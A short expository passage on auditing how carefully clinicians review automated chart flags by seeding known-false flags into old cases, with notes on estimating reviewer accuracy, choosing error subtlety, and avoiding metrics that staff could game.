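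The first reviewer is clearly reading the charts, while the second accepts 85% of all flags, whether or not the chart supports them. Including correct flags matters because a reviewer who rejected flags at random would also catch some of the false ones. Twenty false flags give only a rough estimate of a person's skill. The first reviewer rejected 17 of them (85%), with a 95% interval of 64% to 95%.

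The file must contain enough evidence to show that the false flags are wrong. Very obvious errors test only whether the reviewer looked, and subtle ones also test expertise, so a good audit includes both. The example uses old cases because a false flag for a current patient could lead to a needless and upsetting conversation. Using old cases makes the test hard to run with hospital doctors, who know their own patients and would notice a stranger's chart. For them, a hospital can study accidental errors, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with the miscalculated scores at the child-welfare hotline.

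Staff should know that audits take place, but not which cases are audited. Managers should be careful about using the results to rank individuals. If doctors' appraisals depend on review time, they can leave charts open while doing something else, which makes review time a less reliable measure of careful review.
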